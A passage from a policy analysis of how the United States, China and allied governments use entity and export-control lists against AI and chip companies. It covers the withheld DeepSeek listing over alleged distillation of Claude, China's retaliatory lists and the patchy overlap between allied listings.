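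A listing is supposed to rest on specific facts about an organisation. If officials had reasonable cause to believe that DeepSeek was helping China's military, a deal over rare earths and soybeans did not change the facts behind that belief. Either the danger was smaller than they said or they accepted it in exchange for the deal. Other listed companies will ask why a deal could not spare them too, and foreign governments will find it easier to believe that the listings had commercial motives from the start. Bargaining also shows the other side which kinds of pressure work. China announced its rare-earth controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, and the rule was no longer in force within five weeks of that announcement.

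The Busan deal mixed export controls with farm goods and tariffs, so it differs somewhat from arms control, in which each side usually gives up similar weapons and can check that the other has done so.

Discretion over listing seems most useful when the decision depends on what the company does. If officials had told DeepSeek that they would list it unless it stopped distilling Claude, it would have had a reason to stop. According to Reuters' sources, they held back the listing because of how Beijing might react. DeepSeek could not have known that the committee had approved its listing until the news leaked, and nothing it did would have made publication more or less likely. The delay therefore gave the United States some leverage over China's government but almost none over DeepSeek.

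Officials could protect the list's credibility and still bargain over penalties by publishing their findings separately. The proposed AI Model Extraction Attackers List would do this by making publication compulsory and asset freezes optional. A trade deal might then postpone a penalty, but the evidence would still be public and suppliers would still be warned. A published finding would still anger Beijing, though probably less than an export restriction.

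### China's objections

China objects to both the reasons for US listings and their timing. According to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to the June report on DeepSeek by saying that the United States interprets national security too broadly and abuses the Entity List to "contain and suppress Chinese enterprises". When the Pentagon expanded its 1260H list that month, the commerce ministry complained that the Pentagon had "ignored the consensus" between the two presidents, who had met in Beijing in May, according to Reuters' *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms*.

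The complaint about timing shows a drawback of bargaining over lists. An act of Congress requires the Pentagon to update the 1260H list every year, regardless of what the presidents discussed. But once Washington has traded one restriction, Beijing has some reason to treat the next one as a broken promise.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the July threat in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said the accusations of distillation had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on them, and that some already lead the world. It also accused the United States of a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models. It noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models.

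The argument about timing is weak, since a developer can distil a model within weeks of its release and use the results late in its own training. The charge of a double standard is stronger, but it depends on how the American companies used Chinese models. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models for others to download and adapt, while Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The start-ups' request concerns who would bear the cost of restrictions, not whether distillation took place.

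### China's own lists

China has built a set of lists that partly mirror the American ones.

| Measure | What it forbids | Some of those named |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | Varies by notice; Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with some of those named | Lockheed Martin affiliates; Skydio, a drone maker |
| Export control list | Supplying them with Chinese goods that have both civilian and military uses | Red Cat and Teal Drones; MP Materials and USA Rare Earth |
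| Government purchasing ban | Buying their products for Chinese public bodies | Lockheed Martin; Shield AI, which makes military AI |
| Countermeasures list | Any transaction or cooperation with them by people or organisations in China | Altana Technologies; Human Rights in China |

China's Unreliable Entity List held more than 70 names by November 2025. China's export control list applies abroad, as its American counterpart does, so nobody in any country may pass the restricted Chinese goods to a listed company.

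China used the export control list and the purchasing ban in June 2026, after the Pentagon expanded its 1260H list. The commerce ministry said its export ban was meant both to protect national security and to respond to the Pentagon's "wrongful expansion" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The ten companies under export control mostly make defence equipment or mine and process rare earths.

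The measures were mild in practice. American arms makers sell almost nothing to the Chinese government because the United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, and the purchasing ban exempted American-owned factories in China. Arnold & Porter suggest that Beijing wanted to avoid a serious escalation. But in *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026), Geopolitechs writes that it had expected only a verbal response, because China took no visible action when the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in 2025. China had also never before used a purchasing ban against American companies. Geopolitechs reads this as a warning that American firms outside the defence industry could be next.

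In August China's commerce ministry put Altana, which maps companies' supply chains, and five other organisations on its countermeasures list for assisting US sanctions over Xinjiang, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). It listed a seventh, Compliance Testing LLC, for supporting the US telecoms regulator. These countermeasures could make later US listings less accurate. Officials and exporters rely on firms like Altana to find out who owns or supplies whom, and a research company with clients or staff in China now has a reason to look less closely.

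China's lists have the same credibility problem as the American ones. China eased them after a tariff truce, which would not have removed any security threat the listed companies posed. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China put 11 American companies on its Unreliable Entity List and 16 on its export control list. It suspended both sets of measures after the Busan deal, and in November 2026 it extended the suspensions by two months (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*; Global Times, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 US entities*). It also removed 15 companies that it had put under export control in March 2025.

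### How far allies list the same organisations

The United States and its allies have no common list of AI developers or chip buyers, and their separate lists only partly overlap. Only about a third of the names on Canada's research list were also on the US Entity List. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, put Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC on its export control list in June 2025. That matters more than most allied listings would, because Taiwanese factories can supply goods that American companies are barred from selling.

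Some governments act against a company without listing it. Malaysia told its data centres to avoid Megaspeed the day after the US listing. Singapore has been conducting its own investigation of the company. Officers from the two countries visited the company's premises together in 2025, but Singapore said in November 2026 that the United States had given it only "limited" help with its inquiry into AI chip deals, despite repeated requests. Other governments can hardly list a company on the basis of US evidence they have not seen.

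The withheld listings made it harder to ask allies for more. On 24 April 2026 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but officials in Tokyo or The Hague could see that none of the three was on the Entity List. Allies also have money at stake, because their suppliers have tended to sell more to Chinese companies after the United States lists those companies. They will be less willing to give up those sales if they suspect that Washington may trade the listing away the next year.

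The Busan deal gave them another reason to be cautious. As part of it, China promised to let shipments resume from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner. European companies that needed those chips had to wait for Washington and Beijing to reach a deal.

Allies do cooperate on evidence. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, which found its cyber capabilities well below those of other frontier models. Shared tests like this give both governments the same facts to start from, though they do not oblige either to list anyone. The model-theft bill before Congress would also require a diplomatic strategy for working with allies to detect and prevent distillation, but it does not make matching lists a condition.
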